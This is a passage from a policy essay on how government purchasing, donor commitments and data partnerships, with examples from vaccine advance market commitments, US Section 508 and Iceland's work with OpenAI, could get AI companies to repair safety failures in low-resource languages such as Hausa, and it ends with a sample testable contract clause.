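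Even when a company stays and complies, the government may not get the fix people need. Anthropic built its June filter to stop the one technique in Amazon's report, so its 99 percent success rate against that technique doesn't measure how well the filter handles a different approach, or the same request in Hausa. A law that required companies to pass a fixed test in Hausa would encourage an equally narrow fix, unless a regulator kept changing the questions and penalised refusals of harmless ones. Doing both takes more skilled staff than many governments have.

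People in countries with weak governments depend mostly on fixes made for other countries, and companies can decide where those fixes apply. OpenAI extended some of its Italian changes beyond Europe, and Anthropic gave its new filter to everyone. X applied its limit on editing photographs worldwide but applied its other limit only where the images were illegal. A worldwide fix is often cheaper, because the company doesn't have to maintain different versions or work out where each user is. But when a safeguard annoys paying customers, the company has a reason to apply it only where the law requires it. In a country without such a law, anyone could then still make the pictures of a woman that X blocks in Britain.

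## Public purchasing and government partnerships

A government too small to threaten an AI company can still be its customer. When a health ministry buys a chatbot for its clinics, it pays on behalf of patients who may pay the company nothing themselves. The company can then lose a contract over a fault that hurts those patients. This money counts under S in the rule for repairs because it comes from someone other than the affected users.

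To use this power, the ministry has to set a condition, test whether the product meets it, and withhold payment if it doesn't. Any of these steps can fail. A condition such as "supports Hausa" is too vague, because any model that replies in Hausa meets it. The supplier may test its own product. Officials whose clinics already rely on the chatbot will hesitate to stop paying for it.

Suppose the ministry pays $2 million a year and the repair costs $300,000, as in the earlier example. If the ministry holds back a fifth of the fee until the model passes, the company could lose $400,000, so it should make the repair. But if the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the ministry will pay anyway, its expected loss falls to $200,000, and it would save money by not making the repair.

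### A promise to buy vaccine

In the 2000s pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Those countries couldn't afford the vaccine that had been on sale since 2000. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment, a promise to pay for a product on fixed terms if a company supplies it. NBER's *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations* (2020) describes how the commitment worked.

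The promise has to come early because a vaccine maker must spend money on development and factories before it can sell anything. Once it has, a buyer can bargain the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this will invest too little, or nothing. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) analyses it formally.

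Under the pneumococcal contracts, a maker could charge at most $3.50 a dose. Donors added another $3.50 a dose on the first 21 percent of the doses. On a contract for 300 million doses, the maker would earn $7 a dose on the first 63 million and $3.50 on the other 237 million, or about $1.27 billion. About $220 million of that would be the donors' bonus, which would arrive early, while the maker was still recovering the cost of its factory.

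The scheme began in 2009 under Gavi, an international organisation that helps poorer countries get vaccines. By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, which received more than 160 million doses a year. Gavi reports that 49 percent of children in the countries it supports got the vaccine in 2019, compared with 48 percent worldwide.

Researchers dispute how much of this would have happened without the commitment. In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Kremer, Levin and Snyder compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which reached the same countries at about the same time without a commitment. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in those countries caught up with the rest of the world nearly five years faster. That is encouraging, but a single comparison can't rule out that other differences between the vaccines explain the gap, and *Unjournal Evals*,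 which introduces outside reviews of the paper, describes its figures as "spreadsheet empirics". The pneumococcal vaccine has saved an estimated 700,000 lives, but the commitment deserves credit only for the children who would otherwise have gone unvaccinated, and nobody knows how many there were.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is much more critical. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) calculates that 82 percent of the money went to Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, the only makers until December 2019. The Serum Institute of India, which charged less, got 5 percent. The two large companies built only enough capacity for the doses in their contracts, and shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. MSF also objects that donors chose a disease for which a vaccine already existed, so the money gave companies little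 reason to develop anything new.

Gavi's own final evaluation supports some of this. It found no evidence that the commitment sped up the development of vaccines already in progress, and it judged price competition to be weak. It did find that the commitment made manufacturers confident enough to expand supply, and that coverage was probably higher as a result. An earlier evaluation, Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, had found three to four times the coverage of two comparison vaccines, but listed the commitment as only one of several causes. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the commitment got an existing product to poor countries sooner, but only weak evidence that it led to new products.

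Safeguards for low-resource languages probably need the first kind of help. A donor would mostly be paying companies to use a method they already know, which restored many refusals with 64 examples per language. A repaired model also costs no more to give to the millionth user than to the first, so the donor could offer one payment for passing a test instead of a bonus for each user. MSF's criticism would still apply if the donor chose a bad target, such as refusals in Swahili, which several leading models already handle well.

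### Accessible technology in US agencies

It is harder to check whether software is good enough than it is for donors to count doses. The US government has tried to check this for people with disabilities. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy, build and use technology that disabled people can use too. For example, a blind employee's screen reader must be able to read an agency's forms aloud.

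The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, surveyed 212 agencies and parts of agencies for its *FY 2025 Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment*. They averaged only 1.96 on a five-point scale of compliance, and fewer than half of their most used websites, documents and other technology complied fully. The agencies reported these results themselves, so an independent test might well find more faults.

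Earlier assessments were no better. The first found that less than 30 percent of the most viewed online content complied with federal accessibility standards (FedScoop's *Government not meeting minimum accessibility standards on federal websites, GSA report finds*). In fiscal 2024, only 23 percent of the most visited public websites and 20 percent of pages on internal networks complied (Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA's latest Section 508 assessment*). GSA changed its criteria in 2025 and treats that year's higher figures as a new baseline.

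One reason is that about half of the agencies don't routinely test what they use. Those that do concentrate on websites and largely neglect hardware and software. Congress strengthened the law in 1998, but GSA has only recently produced first drafts of standard tests for hardware and software, so agencies that don't know how to test a program have had little basis for rejecting it.

Oversight has been weak too. Government Executive (2025) found that for more than a decade the Justice Department did not produce the compliance reports the law required. Congress gave GSA a similar task in 2022. In March 2026 the U.S. Access Board, the federal agency that writes the accessibility standards, noted that purchasing practices had improved but that the government still fell short of its legal duty. Apparently, putting better conditions into contracts is easier than making sure suppliers meet them.

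These figures suggest that a rule requiring AI to be safe in every language would achieve little unless it came with a test and someone to run it. They don't show that Section 508 has failed altogether, because nobody knows what agencies would have bought without it.

### Iceland's work with OpenAI

Iceland has gone further than most small countries in getting AI companies to improve their models in its language. Only about 350,000 people speak Icelandic. They are rich, but even if 5 percent of Iceland's population paid $20 a month for ChatGPT, OpenAI would earn less than $5 million a year. Most Icelanders also speak English, so OpenAI would lose very few of those subscriptions if ChatGPT were bad at Icelandic.

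From 2019, Iceland's government funded collections of text, voice recordings and basic language software, and released all of it under licences that let anyone use it for free. In May 2022, Iceland's president and culture minister led a delegation to American technology companies to offer them this material. According to the Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic* (2023), Icelandic was the first language other than English to feature in the development of GPT-4, which OpenAI announced on March 14, 2023.

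The first stage was a form of post-training. According to OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, the Icelandic software company Miðeind recruited 40 volunteers, who gave GPT-4 prompts, chose the best of four answers to each, and edited it into an ideal answer. OpenAI then used these answers to train the model further. Miðeind had earlier tried training GPT-3 on 300,000 examples, with disappointing results. OpenAI reports that as few as 100 examples made a difference with GPT-4, because it was already much better at Icelandic. The model still made grammatical mistakes after this training.

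Iceland then also supplied ordinary text. According to *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), a report by its Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, the text came to more than four billion words, which OpenAI used from GPT-4 Turbo onward. Miðeind's complaints about rare letters and inefficient tokens also helped OpenAI improve the tokenizer for GPT-4o.

Miðeind publishes test scores on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The table gives scores out of 100 for three of its tests. In the first, the model decides which of two things a sentence refers to, so guessing would score about 50.

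| Model | Sentence puzzles | Word endings | Questions from Icelandic Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.0 | 39.1 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 87.8 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 45.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 55.1 | 55.2 | 21.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3 | 88.8 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.8 | 90.8 | 52.7 |

OpenAI's models improved greatly, but so did Anthropic's and Google's, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. The partnership with OpenAI therefore can't fully explain the improvement. Models were getting better at most languages in those years. Iceland's decision to give its data away may also have helped, since OpenAI's competitors could use the same collections.

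Iceland mainly gained models that were more fluent in Icelandic. The ministry acknowledges that work on multilingual models had concentrated on linguistic ability. In September 2024 it asked developers to verify that limits on harmful answers, such as instructions for building bombs, apply in smaller languages as well as in English. The request came eighteen months after GPT-4's release, which suggests that OpenAI had not given the Icelanders this assurance. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), by Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, lists the tests used in the two public rankings of models in Icelandic in October 2025. They cover grammar, reading, reasoning and knowledge, but none measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

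Iceland has since worked with other companies. In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a pilot giving Claude to teachers across the country, calling it one of the first national AI education pilots. ETUCE, the European teachers' union federation, objected to this description in *Iceland's AI Pilot in Education*, explaining that the pilot lasted six months and gave Claude to about 260 teachers and Google's Gemini to around 300 others. Anthropic promised help with lesson plans and mentioned safeguarding the Icelandic language, but its announcement describes no test of how Claude responds to dangerous requests in Icelandic.

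Iceland's relationship with OpenAI now also covers security. On November 4, 2026, the government announced that two Icelandic agencies had obtained a restricted OpenAI model for cyber defence (Teige, *Iceland Brings AI Into Cyber Defense*, 2026). A month earlier, a government-appointed group had made 69 proposals on AI, some about language technology (Iceland Review, *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government*, 2026).

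OpenAI improved its models for Icelandic, a language that could never earn it much, which is evidence against the claim that revenue alone decides which failures get fixed. But Iceland bore a large part of the cost, and OpenAI got good publicity and a test case for other small languages. A poorer country might find it hard to offer as much.

### Paying for data and models

Governments can also fund language technology themselves instead of waiting for a foreign company. In *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller*, Teigland (2026) argues on behalf of Norway's language council that the Nordic countries should develop their own models, because they are a small market for the technology giants, whose interests don't always match those of the region. The European Union has put €7 million into TrustLLM, a three-year project to build a model for Germanic languages, especially those with fewer speakers.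 Miðeind and the University of Iceland share about a fifth of the money.

Larger countries have their own programmes. India's government started Bhashini in 2022 to build translation and speech tools for the country's main languages, partly from recordings and translations that the public donates. The money goes towards fluency, but better translation from Tamil, for example, would also make it easier to check requests with an English filter.

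Singapore's national AI programme develops SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Burmese. The accompanying tests cover safety as well as grammar and culture. Singapore also led the joint test described earlier. A government that pays for tests can help people who never use its own model, because any developer can learn from the results.

Charities have paid for much of the work in Africa. African Next Voices, with funding from the Gates Foundation, recorded thousands of hours of everyday speech in languages including Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. A model can learn the everyday names for a rat poison from such recordings, but not when to refuse a request. Collections of harmful and harmless prompts in African languages, like the one behind AfriGuard, address refusals and are much smaller and cheaper to make.

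Building a model locally doesn't guarantee that it will be safe, as the weak safeguards of India's Sarvam-M show.

### A clause that a buyer could test

Existing rules on buying AI allow a language test. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write contracts that let them keep checking an AI system's performance. The EU's voluntary model contract clauses for AI repeat much of the AI Act's wording on risk and data. Britain's 2020 guidelines advise buyers to consider a system's limitations before choosing it, and India's general financial rules cover all government purchases. An agency could satisfy these broad duties by testing only in English, so a contract would have to be more specific about languages.

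The table sketches what a Nigerian health ministry might ask for. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Term | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and English, as patients really write them | A claim to "support" a language without evidence |
| Unsafe response rate | At most 2 percent in each language, with no averaging | Good English results that hide bad Hausa ones |
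| Over-refusal rate | At most 5 percent of harmless health questions | A model that refuses everything |
| Questions | New, secret, and written by local health workers | Training for the test |
| Judges | Two native speakers whom the supplier doesn't pay | Errors by an AI judge |
| Repair deadline | 30 days, with a fifth of the fee held back until a retest | Known faults that stay open |

The ministry should count an unintelligible answer as a failure, because otherwise a model could pass even if its Hausa is too poor to understand. It should also test the product that patients will use, including its standing instructions and filters, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

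The test needs enough questions to catch rare failures. A model that gives unsafe answers to 2 percent of harmful requests has about a three in four chance of getting through 14 of them without an unsafe answer, so passing a test that short proves almost nothing. Its chance of getting through 150 is only about one in twenty. If the ministry used 150 harmful and 150 harmless questions, and each of the two judges spent three minutes on each answer, they would need about 30 hours between them for each language, which is a small amount of work for a contract worth $2 million.

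Native speakers have to check the questions as well as the answers. Ingimundarson and colleagues, who specialise in Icelandic, examined samples from a dozen Icelandic tests. In one that a machine had translated from English, they found no valid questions, and in another fewer than 10 percent were valid. A test that people had supposedly translated without machine help was also surprisingly poor. The right answer to one question was the country Turkey, but the answer options gave the Icelandic word for the bird instead. By contrast, the sample from a test that people had translated and adapted to Iceland contained no severe flaws.

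### What a contract cannot reach

Most Hausa speakers who use a chatbot probably use a free one that no ministry has bought. If a supplier fixes a failure for a ministry by retraining the model, everyone who uses that model benefits, including those who use it for free, but if it adds a standing instruction or a filter to the ministry's version, only patients at the clinics do. Adding an instruction or a filter is usually quicker and cheaper, so a ministry that wants to protect the wider public would have to ask for retraining, and would probably have to pay more.

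Many ministries can't pay enough to get a failure fixed. If a ministry spends $100,000 a year on a chatbot, even withholding the entire fee wouldn't make a $300,000 repair worthwhile for the vendor. Buying together would help, as it did when Gavi negotiated for 73 countries at once. Donors could add money, although Secure PCV's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026) warns that pressure on funding is growing even for vaccines, which have a long record of saving lives.

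A buyer that depends on one supplier also has little power to enforce anything. Iceland avoided this in its schools by trying Claude and Gemini at the same time. But a second supplier is useful only if its model is good in the language the buyer needs, and buyers can't judge that from its results in English. Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Google's small Gemini 3 Flash does better in Irish than the larger Gemini 3 Pro.

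A government has even less influence when a company donates its product, because it has no payment to withhold. Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda, for instance, includes credits for government developers to use its models, along with training and support for the health ministry. Rwanda could still ask for test results in Kinyarwanda before it lets patients rely on Claude. The company wants the partnership to succeed and lead to others, which gives the government some influence. That influence is probably greatest before the government expands a pilot to the whole country.
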